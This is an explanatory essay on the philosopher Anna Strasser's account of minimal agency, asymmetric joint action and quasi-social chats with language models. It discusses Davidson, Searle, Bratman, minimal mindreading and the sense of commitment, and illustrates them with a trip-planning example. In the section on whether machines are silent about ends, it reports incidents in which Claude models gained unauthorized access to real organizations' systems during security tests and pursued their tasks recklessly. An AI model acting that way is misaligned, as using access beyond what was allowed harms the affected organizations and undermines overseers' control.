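# Anna Strasser on minimal agency and language models as conversational partners

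## Why standard theories of action count every machine as a tool

Anna Strasser is an independent philosopher in Berlin who works on how people interact with artificial systems, from social robots to large language models (LLMs). LLMs are neural networks that are trained on large amounts of text and produce language in response to a prompt. A central question is whether a person chatting with an LLM is using a tool, talking to themselves, or doing something together with a partner. In workshop slides, Strasser (2024) asks whether people who chat with machines "in some sense, act jointly with a collaborator". Standard philosophical theories of action rule out joint action with any machine, whatever its features, and Strasser's account begins as an objection to those theories.

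According to the web page of Cognition, Value and Behavior, a research group at LMU Munich, Strasser held postdoctoral positions in Freiburg (2004–07) and at the Berlin School of Mind and Brain (2009–16), spent part of 2018 at Tufts University with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then founded the DenkWerkstatt Berlin and went freelance. Strasser is an associate researcher in the group and was a visiting fellow at the University of California, Riverside, from March to June 2023, working with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Strasser's book *Inbetweenism* was published in 2026.

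Strasser's project long predates today's chatbots. Strasser's first book, *Kognition künstlicher Systeme* ("Cognition of Artificial Systems"), dated 2004 in some of Strasser's own reference lists and 2006 in others, already asked whether artificial systems can act. According to the publisher's description, philosophy had failed to reach a positive answer because its concept of action was tailored to human beings. Strasser kept that concept and added a less demanding one, the quasi-action (*Quasi-Handlung*). A quasi-action differs from simpler behaviour mainly in how flexibly the system processes information. A ticket machine that gives the same response to the same button would rank low by this measure, and a system that learns from a failed attempt and finds another route would rank higher. The book's chapters discuss what such flexibility might involve: a model of a changing environment,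 anticipation of what other systems will do, planning, and several kinds of learning.

### Action and mere behaviour

The distinction between action and mere behaviour made a less demanding concept of agency seem necessary. A person whose leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee is merely behaving, while a person who kicks a ball is acting. Philosophers base the distinction on intention, and many presuppose that machines cannot have intentions. *The AI-Stance*, which Strasser wrote with the philosopher Michael Wilby, traces what follows from this presupposition. If a machine only behaves, it cannot take part in a joint action, which is something two or more participants do together, such as cooking a meal, and not merely side by side. Nor can it be a social agent, which takes part in a social interaction as a participant and not only as an object. Interacting with a conversational robot is then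 tool use, just as using a hammer is.

Standard theories classify a machine as a tool because of what it is able to be, whatever role it happens to play. People can also serve as tools, as Strasser points out in the 2022 chapter *From Tool Use to Social Interactions*, but they remain social agents when someone uses them that way. On the standard view, a machine can only be a tool. The chapter also notes that this stretches the meaning of "tool", because users normally control their tools, yet engineers already build "out-of-the-loop" systems that leave a human no chance to intervene.

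### Davidson's web of beliefs

Donald Davidson, one of the most influential philosophers of action of the twentieth century, gave the most developed argument for such a demanding standard of agency. Strasser was already a Davidson specialist, with a 2008 book on his theory of meaning listed in the directory PhilPeople. Strasser and Wilby reconstruct his argument in four steps.

1. An event is someone's action only if it is intentional under some description.
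2. Such a description gives the agent's reason, and a reason consists of a belief and a desire that both cause the action and rationalize it, meaning that they show why it made sense to the agent.
3. No belief or desire can exist alone. Each has its content only through its links to many others.
4. Only a being with a large and mostly coherent web of beliefs and desires can therefore act.

Suppose someone pours a cup of coffee and thereby wakes a flatmate. This single event is intentional as pouring coffee but not as waking the flatmate, because only the first description connects with what the person wanted and believed. Strasser and Wilby ask what the intention to pour coffee would amount to in someone who did not know what pouring is, or that one can pour liquids. Without the belief that coffee is a liquid, the desire for a cup of it would no longer explain why the person tips the pot.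 The intention depends on other beliefs and desires, which depend on still others. Davidson concluded that this holism "makes the distinction between having any and having none dramatic", since a creature has the whole web or has no beliefs at all. He also argued that the web requires language, so on his view only creatures with speech can be agents.

None of the four steps is about machines, so to exclude machines Strasser and Wilby have to add a premise on Davidson's behalf, that artificial systems lack the flexibility and systematicity of human thought. This was a fair description of the social robots they were considering in 2022. It fits current LLMs much less well, since they can explain what pouring is, infer that coffee will run off a flat plate, and keep such answers consistent over a long exchange. A Davidsonian who still wants to exclude LLMs must claim that the sentences they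 produce do not express beliefs. That may be right, but the coffee argument does not establish it.

### Searle's biology and Bratman's shared plans

In the 1984 Reith Lectures, John Searle argued against "strong AI", the thesis that the right program is enough for a mind. He held that "mental states are biological phenomena", as much a part of an organism's life as growth, digestion or the secretion of bile. Strasser and Wilby infer that, on this view, something without the right biological make-up has no genuine intentions and therefore does not act, so every exchange with a machine is tool use rather than joint action.

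Davidson and Searle thus exclude machines for unrelated reasons. Davidson's condition concerns how a mind is organized, while Searle's concerns what it is made of, so an infant fails the first but meets the second. A machine with a flawless web of beliefs, if there could be one, would satisfy Davidson's holism but still fail Searle's condition.

Acting together demands even more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* entry discusses Searle's example, which compares people who each run to a shelter independently with performers who run to it as part of a piece. Their movements may be identical, but for Searle the difference is that each performer's "I am running to the shelter" derives from an intention of the form "we are running to the shelter".

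Michael Bratman explains shared intention through ordinary individual intentions that interlock, without a special we-intention. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, calls this the leading and best developed account, and describes its core as interconnected planning, in which each partner's plans concern the other's plans as well as the goal and the surroundings. Both partners must also intend the goal itself. Strasser and Wilby illustrate this requirement with two cooks who make a hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint. Even if the sauce turns out well, the cooks have not truly collaborated.

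In Strasser's reading, Bratman's conditions require partners to share common knowledge, command concepts such as belief and intention, and be able to make explicit commitments. The 2022 chapter objects that these conditions exclude young children, some disabled people and all non-human animals. But Strasser's own summary presents shared intention as the essential condition of joint action "among human adults", and an account of adults does not have to cover young children. The objection therefore applies to those who use Bratman's conditions as a test for everyone.

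### Infants, animals and gradual development

The first reply to these theories comes from developmental psychology and the study of animals. Strasser and Wilby argue that infants and some animals have social abilities that strongly suggest they can take an active part in joint actions, even without a Davidsonian web of beliefs. Strasser and Wilby cite, among other work, research by Felix Warneken and colleagues on cooperation in young children and chimpanzees. Strasser also gives the example of hide-and-seek. An adult playing with a small child experiences the game as something the two do together, although the child lacks the concepts and commitments that Bratman describes. In a note in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?* (2015), Strasser credits Stephen Butterfill with an objection to Bratman based on simple cooperation between very young children who do not yet fully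 understand other minds.

A follower of Davidson can answer that small children behave in complicated ways but do not yet act. Experiments alone cannot settle the matter, because they record what children do, and the dispute is over whether that counts as action. But if anything that cannot act is at best a tool, then a parent playing hide-and-seek with a small child is playing with a tool, which hardly anyone will accept. This objection is strongest for chimpanzees and for infants who cannot yet speak, since a child old enough for hide-and-seek already talks and plainly has many beliefs. It succeeds against the claim that nobody can be a social partner without language and a full web of beliefs.

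Strasser and Wilby's second reply is conceptual. If there is nothing between having no beliefs and having the whole web, then each child must at some moment leap from one state to the other, and so must the human lineage at some point in its evolution. They find this implausible because both transitions look gradual and depend partly on learning. This is a good argument against a leap, but it doesn't quite refute a threshold. A Davidsonian could say that the ingredients of thought accumulate slowly until they amount to a mind, just as water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature. Davidson would then need a way to describe those ingredients, which he can't do in terms of "all" and "none".

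Gradualism also poses a problem for Strasser. The 2015 chapter observes in another note that if the ability to act develops by degrees, the line between behaviour and action becomes blurred. Seven years later Strasser accepted this and called agency a gradual concept, with minimal agency (the capacity to act toward a goal without the full set of concepts, beliefs and desires that standard theories require) at one end and full agency at the other. Such a scale needs a lower limit that excludes thermostats. Children's progress along the scale does not show that any machine has even minimal agency.

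### Is biology only one way to be an agent?

Infants and chimpanzees cannot serve as counterexamples to Searle, because they are alive, they feel, and they have the kind of brain in which he located the mind. The same is true of every other uncontroversial social partner, so no counterexample of this sort is available. Strasser and Wilby instead rely on multiple realization, the idea that one ability can be produced in different ways, for instance by a brain or by a computer. The way living beings meet the conditions for agency may be just one way of meeting them.

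This reply is weaker than the other two because it sets one assumption against another. Strasser and Wilby propose "starting from the assumption" that agency has several realizations. The studies they cite do show social abilities realized in various ways, but all of those ways are biological.

The issue depends on whether acting is more like digestion or addition. A computer model of a stomach digests nothing, but a calculator really does add numbers, even though no brain is involved. Searle thought the mind was like digestion, while Strasser thinks at least some of what agency requires is like addition. In *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, Strasser (2021) concedes that machines are unlikely ever to have consciousness or emotions, so the disagreement is about whether an agent needs them. Searle's assertion that minds are biological doesn't settle this any more than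 the opposite assumption does, and someone who thinks acting means carrying out a conscious intention will see no reason to change their mind.

Strasser also points out that people have repeatedly come to recognize as social agents those they once excluded, including women, children, other ethnic groups and some animals. Aristotle could still describe slaves as "animate tools". This history is a reason not to be confident about where we draw the boundary now. But it is poor evidence about machines, because the people whom earlier societies excluded had the relevant abilities all along, and it is disputed whether machines have any of them.

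### Who has to show what

Strasser and Wilby say that once the two theories are set aside, what remains is "the default assumption that some artificial systems are capable of participating in joint action". This does not follow. Davidson claimed that a web of beliefs is necessary for action. Infants show that it is not, so lacking one does not disqualify a machine, but this does not show that any machine meets whatever weaker condition infants meet. Later in the same section, Strasser and Wilby settle for keeping "an open mind", which their arguments do support.

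At one point they also rely on the human participant's impression, seeing no reason to rank an exchange below intentional action when it intuitively feels like shared agency. Strasser's 2022 chapter gives good grounds for distrusting this feeling. It recounts a report by Kate Darling, a researcher on human–robot interaction, about people who had played with Pleo, a robotic dinosaur, and then refused to tie it up, strike it or "kill" it. Their reluctance was real, but it is evidence about people, not about the robot. Strasser therefore asks for more than a subjective impression. Someone who ascribes social abilities to a machine must show that it uses them to contribute to the interaction.

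Both sides therefore have a claim to defend. Anyone who holds that no machine could ever be a partner needs an argument for that principle, and neither Davidson's web nor Searle's biology supplies one that a sceptic has to accept. Anyone who holds that a particular robot or LLM is a partner has to say what it does that a tool does not, and then produce the evidence. Even then, Strasser's view has an alternative, which is to keep classing machines as tools and add a new class of "social tools". Strasser suspects that this label would miss the reciprocal exchange of social information, in which each side sends signals and responds to the other's. Whether it would depends on what machines can do with such signals.

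Strasser's 2021 paper distinguishes social from moral agency, using animals as the example. People can interact socially with a dog without holding it morally responsible. On this view, counting a machine as a partner in a joint action would not make it an appropriate target for blame.

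## What a machine needs to take part in a joint action

Strasser suggests that a machine might contribute to a joint action even if it can perform no intentional action by itself. In the 2015 chapter on collective action, Strasser does not dispute the common view that an individual human action is always intentional under some description, but doubts that every participant in a joint action has to meet that standard. Participants must anticipate each other's behaviour and coordinate with it, but they may not need joint attention or a theory of mind, the ability to think about other people's mental states. Strasser concludes that "pure goal-directedness" together with some social and cognitive abilities may be enough.

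Goal-directedness is a modest requirement. Strasser counts as planning any information processing that finds a way from a starting state to a goal state, which a route-finding app does whenever someone enters an address. Yet in the 2021 paper on responsibility, Strasser classes following such an app as tool use, because the driver decides whether to take its advice and the app has no obvious way to intervene. Whether a machine can take part in a joint action therefore depends mostly on its social abilities. In the 2015 chapter, Strasser describes these partly in terms of appearances. The system behaves as if it could read social hints, and people treat it as if it had mental states. A good puppeteer can create the same impression with a puppet, even though the puppet has no social abilities.

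In *From tools to social agents* (2020), Strasser replaced this sketch with minimal necessary conditions, some for agency and some for coordination. *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?* (Strasser, 2024), a set of slides for a talk in Göttingen, gives a fuller version. In that version, a minimal joint action requires minimal agency and minimal coordination, and coordination involves anticipating the partner, having a minimal sense of commitment, and exchanging social information. The 2021 paper also requires that a social agent be able to influence the outcome.

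Strasser needs jointly sufficient conditions to show that some machine is a partner, because necessary conditions can only rule candidates out. In the 2021 paper, she makes this stronger claim, arguing that artificial systems can qualify as social agents if they have minimal agency and enough social competence to exchange social information and affect the result.

### Partners with unequal abilities

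Strasser allows one partner to meet the conditions to a lesser degree than the other. Her model is the asymmetric joint action, in which the participants have very unequal abilities, as when an adult acts with a small child. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich 2016) describes such an experiment with 18-month-old children. An adult and a child had to pull opposite ends of a tube at the same time to get the stickers inside. The adult understood the task, the purpose of the experiment and roughly what an 18-month-old would do. The children understood far less, but they managed the task, and many of them tried to get the adult to carry on when he abruptly stopped.

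If this is a joint action, then partners don't need equal abilities to act jointly. The adult can make up for much of what the child lacks, for example by waiting until the child has a grip on the tube. Strasser applies the same reasoning to a human and a robot, or a human and an LLM. But the machine need not be the weaker partner in every respect. The 2021 paper points out that artificial systems can store and process more data in less time than people can, and in that respect their role is closer to the adult's.

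The comparison shows less about machines than about children. An 18-month-old wants the stickers, enjoys the game and is disappointed when it stops. Perhaps a participant can do without an adult's concepts only if it has such desires and feelings. To extend the conclusion from children to machines, Strasser also has to assume multiple realization, which the experiment gives no evidence for.

### Anticipating others without the concept of belief

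Adults often anticipate what others will do by reasoning about their beliefs. For example, if someone looking for her keys thinks they are in the drawer, we expect her to open it. For partners who cannot reason like this, Strasser borrows the notion of minimal mindreading from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), they ask what someone could represent to keep track of other people's beliefs without representing them as beliefs. By analogy, a person who has never heard of toxins can still avoid much dangerous food by refusing whatever smells foul. Butterfill and Apperly look for something that could help someone track beliefs in the way that smell helps this person track toxicity.

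They find it by adding abilities one at a time to an imaginary creature. The creature first learns to see bodily movements as directed to goals, meaning outcomes that the movements occur in order to bring about. It then learns that others can act on an object only if they have "encountered" it, which roughly requires the object to have been near enough, lit and not behind a barrier. The third step adds "registration", a relation between an individual, an object and a place. An individual registers an object at the place where it last encountered it, and can succeed in acting on the object only if it registers the object correctly. Finally, the creature learns that others will act as if an object were where they register it, even if it has since moved.

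Butterfill and Apperly apply this to an experiment by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon. Infants watched while an adult saw a piece of melon go into one box. The melon then moved to another box while the adult was away. The infants' looking times suggested that they expected the adult to reach into the first box. On the usual interpretation, the infants attributed a false belief to the adult. But an infant who grasped only that the adult registered the melon in the first box would have the same expectation. Butterfill and Apperly claim only that this simpler understanding would be enough for the task, not that infants actually rely on it.

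Registration is more limited than belief. For example, people can have beliefs about an object that never existed, but they cannot register one. Critics have also argued that the account cannot explain how flexibly infants respond to other minds. Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, reply that the account is compatible with the development of more sophisticated mindreading, which draws on general knowledge. Strasser does not need the account to be true of infants, only that something could coordinate with a partner in this way. However, a machine with only this ability would be useful mainly for tasks that depend on where things are.

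Of Strasser's conditions, this is the one machines are most likely to meet. Butterfill and Apperly specify what the creature has to compute and deliberately leave open how it does so. A robot could meet the specification by recording who was in the room when each object moved and using that record to predict where each person will look for it. If a machine can have some mental abilities just by performing the right computation, this is surely one of them. But meeting such a simple condition does little by itself to qualify a machine as a partner, since a warehouse security system might keep the same records without being anyone's partner.

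### A commitment that only one side feels

In the strict philosophical sense, a commitment requires one person to assure another that they will do something and the other to acknowledge this, with both aware that it has happened. Michael and colleagues wanted to explain why people feel bound even when nobody has promised anything. Suppose Carla is running for a lift and Victor is standing next to the button that holds the door. Carla has a sense that Victor is committed to the extent that she expects him to press the button because his contribution is crucial to her goal. Victor has a sense of being committed to the extent that he is motivated to press it by his belief that she expects him to.

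This sense of commitment comes in degrees, while an assurance has either been given or not. Two factory workers who have smoked together every afternoon for three weeks owe each other little explanation for a missed day, but after three years they seem to owe more. The weaker notion also fits the findings on children better. In one experiment, three-year-olds protested more when an adult broke off a game after explicitly committing to it than when the adult had made no commitment. In another, children heard stories about a boy who didn't turn up at a swimming pool, and only the oldest group, with an average age of nine and a half, judged him naughtier if he had agreed to come.

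Carla's expectation and Victor's motivation can occur separately. She may count on him while he stares at his phone, or he may hold the door for someone who was heading for the stairs. Strasser makes use of this in the 2024 slides, where one component is enough and only one participant needs to have it. In what Strasser calls the "most minimal case", only the human has any sense of commitment.

But this condition places no demand on the machine. Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of Frank, who relies on his mobile phone for the address of a party. The battery dies, and he gets angry at the phone as though it had betrayed him. Frank has the relevant kind of expectation and the phone has nothing corresponding to it, so the example meets the condition in its most minimal form. The condition would also cover a child who waits for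 a teddy bear to finish its tea.

A defender of the condition could insist on the exact definition. Carla expects Victor to act because she needs him to, whereas most people expect an address from a phone because they saved it there. The exact definition would therefore exclude much ordinary reliance on devices, but it would do so because of how their owners think. The same phone could meet the condition if its owner were more sentimental, so a condition that depends on the user's attitude cannot separate a partner from a toy.

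Michael and Salice do not face this problem because they want to help engineers build robots that people will rely on and make an effort for, such as a robot nurse whose patients take their pills because they told it they would. For that purpose, it is enough that the patient feels committed, and Michael and Salice stay neutral on whether robots can really commit themselves. They also say that a robot might do its part because it registers that a person expects it to, or might itself expect the person to contribute.

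Strasser could demand the first of these and drop the most minimal case. The requirement would then at least concern the machine. A household robot, for example, would have to notice that someone was waiting for it to hold the other end of a sheet, and put that ahead of vacuuming. It is debatable whether this would amount to a sense of commitment. Michael and Salice mention the objection that a robot cannot resist temptation, because it always does whatever its program ranks highest.

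### Which conditions separate a partner from a toy

As the account stands, the conditions on the machine's own abilities have to rule out things that can't take part in a joint action. The requirement of minimal agency excludes the teddy bear and a doll that plays recorded sentences. It doesn't exclude the route-finding app, at least if planning in Strasser's broad 2015 sense is enough for agency.

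Requiring influence on the outcome excludes more cases. Strasser applies this requirement to vehicles in a 2021 paper. A car under the driver's total control is a tool. A person who can only start a vehicle and cannot intervene afterwards contributes too little for a social interaction. Strasser finds a new type of social interaction only between these extremes, where both the person and the system can intervene. Strasser also imagines replacing a driving instructor with an assistance system that takes over when the learner gets into difficulty.

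Even this system might not be a partner. If it reacts only to lane markings and other cars, it would behave the same way with a sandbag in the driver's seat. A human instructor notices that the learner is looking at the wrong mirror, says so, and waits to see whether the learner has understood. The instructor differs from the system in anticipating and in exchanging social information, so these two conditions have to distinguish partners from sophisticated equipment.

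Strasser does not set out a test for them, but an experimenter could keep a task fixed and change only what the human partner knows, looks at or asks for. If the machine's contribution changes in ways that suit the partner, and its signals help the partner to adjust, information is flowing in both directions. A talking doll and the lane-keeping system would both fail. A machine could pass without understanding anything, as someone who agrees with Searle would object, but the test is meant to detect participation in Strasser's minimal sense, which does not require consciousness.

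Strasser also raises the difficulty that an artificial agent seems to be a social agent only during the interaction and then to "turn back into a tool", at the latest when someone switches it off. A sleeping child does not become a tool, and Strasser's conditions don't explain this difference, since a robot on standby retains its abilities much as the child does. Our sense that the child is still a social being probably depends on things the conditions omit, such as the child's feelings and relationships.

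### The AI-stance

If a machine takes part in a joint action, its human partner needs a way to predict and explain its behaviour. Strasser and Wilby approach this through Daniel Dennett's three "stances" that a person can take toward a thing. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts its behaviour from its physical make-up. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that it will do what it was built to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent and works out what it will do from its beliefs and desires.

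Strasser and Wilby think the intentional stance attributes too much to machine partners. They argue that it brings back the demanding conditions on agency that they have rejected, and that some philosophers infer that anything capable of intentional action is also open to moral blame. This is a weak objection to Dennett. He was willing to take the intentional stance toward a chess computer simply because doing so predicts its moves, and Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that he reserved a separate "personal stance" for ethical beings.

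Their better objection is that a machine behaves rationally only within the domain it was designed for. A chess program can reply well to an attack on its queen, but it won't respond to a fire in the room. The design stance has the opposite fault because it leaves out the rational patterns the system does show within its domain. This argument fits the systems of 2022 better than it fits current LLMs, which can discuss a chess position, a tenancy agreement and a recipe in one conversation, so that it is no longer obvious where their domain ends.

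The proposal therefore depends mainly on a second contrast, between means and ends. True collaboration requires intending the end. The cook who helps to make a hollandaise sauce at gunpoint may choose the means well but does not intend the end, and Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend one either. They distinguish instrumental rationality, the ability to find suitable means to ends already fixed, from reflective rationality, the ability to choose, evaluate and reconsider the ends themselves. They hold that machines have only instrumental rationality, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that in current AI research a machine's objective comes from outside, as a goal or a reward. The designer may build it in, or the user may supply it.

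Taking the AI-stance means treating a machine partner as fully rational about means but as having no rationality about ends. Strasser and Wilby suggest that people who are expert about means tend to be expert about ends too. But a person might defer completely to a machine about how to do something, even though machines are "completely silent" on what is worth doing.

The stance cannot show that a machine is a partner, because Strasser and Wilby recommend it only for systems that are already taking part in a social interaction. They also quote Dennett, who thought that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, lacked ends of its own and would remain merely a tool until it could join in giving and evaluating reasons. Strasser and Wilby accept his description of what is missing but not his conclusion. They can point out that a toddler does not evaluate reasons either. But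 the toddler with the tube wants the stickers, and a dog that drops a ball at someone's feet has picked the game, so both have ends without reflecting on them. A machine with no ends of its own would lack something that even these very unequal partners have, as does the cook at gunpoint, who wants to survive.

### Are machines silent about ends?

Strasser and Wilby's premise is partly a claim about how machines behave, so it can be tested against the systems of 2026. They do not carry out this test, which uses evidence that did not exist when they wrote.

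LLMs now refuse some requests on the ground that they are harmful, and may explain to a user who asks for help with a poisoning what is wrong with the plan. In doing so, the model appears to evaluate an end. Because developers train models to refuse such requests, Strasser and Wilby could reply that the model has received a further goal from outside, which outranks the user's. It would then be applying a ranking that someone else has fixed, which is different from reconsidering what to value.

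This reply is reasonable but incomplete. People also get their first values from others, and we don't conclude that they can't reflect on those values. The important question is whether a system can revise its standards for good reasons, including standards it got from training. Neither a refusal nor a thoughtful explanation shows whether it can, because training could produce both without that ability.

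Other evidence seems to favour Strasser and Wilby, because it describes model behaviour that looks very much like skill with means and indifference to ends. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of the problems behind such incidents.

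However, it does not show that the models were unable to evaluate ends. People absorbed in a task also ignore signs that they should stop, and we call them reckless because we think they could have stopped. The models had also been given a reason to regard the task as harmless, and they were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. The cases also do not show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar or greater severity, but it was looking for break-ins, not for every failure to question a goal.

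The two kinds of evidence leave open whether any machine has reflective rationality. But the refusals count against the AI-stance as Strasser and Wilby formulate it, because a stance is supposed to help people predict what their partner will do. Someone who expects an LLM to find the best means to whatever end they propose will sometimes be wrong. They would predict its behavior better if they assumed that its developer had given it some standing ends, which can conflict with their own. Strasser and Wilby already allow that a designer can build in a goal, so adding this assumption would change their theory only slightly.

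## What Strasser says a chat with a language model is

Strasser thinks a chat with an LLM can fall somewhere between using a tool and talking with a person, a view she developed with Eric Schwitzgebel. In *Quasi-Sociality* (2023), they ask how far people act jointly with a collaborator when they chat with machines. They suggest that current or future AI may produce exchanges that are neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction. In the 2024 Göttingen slides, Strasser states their view more directly, saying that interactions with LLMs "are, or can be, quasi-social".

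A quasi-social interaction appropriately draws on a person's social skills, although the partner is not a full social agent. Saying that chats "can be" quasi-social allows for some that are plain tool use, such as asking a chatbot to convert miles into kilometres. Joint action is a further step, and Strasser and Schwitzgebel suggest only that future LLMs might be "junior participants in asymmetric joint actions". A chat could therefore be quasi-social without being a joint action.

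### When a social response is more than a metaphor

Strasser and Schwitzgebel call a response to a machine quasi-social only if the machine has features that make the response "more than just metaphorically apt". A driver who pleads with a cold engine to start is only pretending to address it, since turning the key in silence works just as well. Someone who tells a chatbot that they meant the other Frankfurt is clearing up a misunderstanding, a skill they learned from talking with people. The skill works here because the chatbot's next reply depends on the correction.

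This standard could be easy or hard to meet, depending on what makes a social response apt. If a response is apt whenever it gets a useful result, a voice-controlled lamp meets the standard to a small degree. If the response also has to be partly true of the machine, a user who says that a chatbot misunderstood is right only if the chatbot can in some sense understand. Strasser's slides describe a machine that "rightly draws social reactions", which suggests the harder standard. To show that an LLM meets that standard, we need evidence about the LLM as well as its users.

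Some of Strasser's reasons for wanting a middle position are ethical. She argues that treating every machine as a mere tool leaves "responsibility gaps," where nobody can blame the machine and the people involved may have a good excuse because they could not control it. That view also makes it hard to justify social norms for how people treat machines. But treating some machines as moral agents or as beings with moral claims could lead people to put machines before humans. It would also leave no sensible way to deal with a machine's wrongdoing, since prison would be pointless.

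These drawbacks of the two extreme positions are not evidence about what LLMs are. A responsibility gap would be unwelcome, but that doesn't make a machine more of a partner. Quasi-sociality would not close the gap either, because Strasser separates social agency from moral agency.

Another of her reasons is that social neuroscientists use avatars and other artificial systems in experiments on human behaviour. Strasser argues that they could not do so if interactions with these systems had nothing in common with interactions between people. But this evidence, like people's reluctance to hurt the robotic dinosaur Pleo, is about people rather than machines.

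### Planning a trip with a chatbot

Suppose Mira asks a chatbot to help her plan four days in Lisbon with her father. She gives it the dates and a budget, and it suggests starting with a walk through the steep old town. When she replies that her father can't manage stairs, the chatbot moves the walk to the flat riverside and asks whether he would like a rest after lunch. Mira hadn't thought of that. She answers that he gets tired but never admits it, and adds that she thinks a museum she wants to see is open on Monday, when it is actually closed.

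Both sides are goal-directed in Strasser's broad sense. We can see this in the conversation, where each new restriction changes the plan but the dates and the budget stay the same. Only Mira wants the holiday, but being goal-directed in this sense does not require the chatbot to want anything.

Anticipation is harder to assess, because minimal mindreading doesn't apply well to a chat. Butterfill and Apperly's imaginary creature keeps track of where others last encountered an object, and Strasser describes the processes involved as implicit, nonverbal and automatic. A chatbot that receives only text cannot see where Mira looks, and her mistake is about opening hours, not an object's location. To anticipate what she will do on Monday, it has to infer her beliefs from what she writes, which is more than the minimal condition requires.

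In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models with 13,000 questions. In some questions, the user states a belief and then asks the model whether the user holds it. The right answer is yes, even if the belief is false. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 98.2% of the time when the belief was true but only 64.4% of the time when it was false. The newer models in the study were right 95% of the time when a third person held the false belief, but only 62.6% of the time when the user did.

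Mira is the user in her chat, so the lower figure applies to her. But the higher figure suggests that the models could represent a false belief, and that something else interfered when the belief was the user's. They may simply have corrected the user too quickly. Mira needs the correction, but the chatbot must also take into account that she has planned her Monday around the museum.

High scores on such tests also need careful interpretation because the test questions may have been in a model's training data, as Strasser (2025) notes in *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis*. She cites Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, who found that models did consistently worse when familiar tasks were changed so that memorized solutions no longer worked. Stories about false beliefs are common in psychology textbooks, so a model might reproduce the pattern without tracking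 what anyone believes. On this evidence, the LLMs of early 2025 partly met the condition, and the stronger models of late 2026 may well do better.

In Strasser's most minimal version of commitment, Mira meets the condition on her own, because she expects the chatbot to remember the stairs and will feel let down if it later suggests climbing a tower. The chatbot may write that it will keep the stairs in mind, which sounds like an assurance. But its later suggestions might avoid stairs only because Mira's message about them is still in the text it processes. An experimenter could delete the assurance and see whether the later suggestions change. If they don't, there is little reason to call the assurance a commitment.

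The chat most clearly meets the condition of exchanging social information. Once Mira reveals that her father hides his tiredness, the chatbot can plan a long lunch that doesn't look like a rest. Its question about resting also helped her see something she had missed. The plan for a friend who runs marathons would be different, even for the same city and dates. In the slides, Strasser lists "sharing a world model" alongside this condition. The conversation partly provides such a model, since both sides can use "the second day" to refer to the same day. But the chatbot has only what Mira types, while a friend across the table might also have noticed how long she hesitated before answering.

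If we take Strasser's conditions literally, and partial success at anticipation is enough, this chat is already a minimal joint action. Strasser and Schwitzgebel were more cautious at the end of 2023, when they described joint action as a possibility for future models. Today's models may be the ones they had in mind. But a good chatbot of 2023 could have managed much of the Lisbon conversation, so it is unclear what they thought was still missing. If they thought the models lacked a stake in how the trip turns out, Strasser needs to add that to her conditions.

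### Can a model pass for Daniel Dennett?

Strasser had already helped to test how closely an LLM could imitate a particular thinker. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 by training it further on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model, which they called DigiDan, ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each question without picking the best ones. Then they asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

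Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, well short of the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose at least one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary research participants did little better than chance.

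The result was striking for a model that predates ChatGPT, but the test measured how closely DigiDan's answers resembled Dennett's, not whether it could hold a conversation. Each answer stood alone, and nobody could ask DigiDan to explain what it meant. Producing answers that resemble Dennett's also isn't the same as thinking like him. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) writes that on one question the model arguably expressed Dennett's views more faithfully than Dennett himself did. A living philosopher can depart from his earlier writing, and doing so would lower his score on a test of resemblance.

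A newer experiment did involve conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%.

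The instruction changed how the model presented itself, not what it could do. If passing for a person were enough to make a system an interlocutor, a few lines of instruction would have made GPT-4.5 one. Passing for an adult human is not necessary either, since a four-year-old can be an interlocutor. Keeping up a five-minute chat does take some responsiveness, so the experiment is weak evidence that information flows in both directions. The Lisbon chat gives better evidence because it shows whether the machine's contributions change to suit its partner, even though Mira knows throughout that she is talking to a machine.

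### Inbetweenism and the trouble with a third category

*Inbetweenism* (Strasser, 2026) extends this approach from chats to the status of artificial systems in general. According to the publisher's description, Strasser argues that if "tool" and "social agent" are the only categories, either all artificial systems are tools without ethical status, or some may be treated like living agents. People then move too quickly to one extreme, either denying machines any relevant abilities or attributing too many to them. Strasser proposes a spectrum with many categories in between.

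Her 2024 slides contain examples of both mistakes. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sentient. Strasser thinks he gave too much weight to how human it seemed in conversation. Others emphasize that LLMs come about in a completely different way from sentient humans. Strasser objects that they overlook the possibility of multiple realization.

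In the slides, Strasser also pairs quasi-social with fully social interaction, minimal with full agency, and asymmetric quasi-social joint action with full joint action. She sketches a scale from mere tool use, through social interaction with machines, animals and infants, to interaction between adults.

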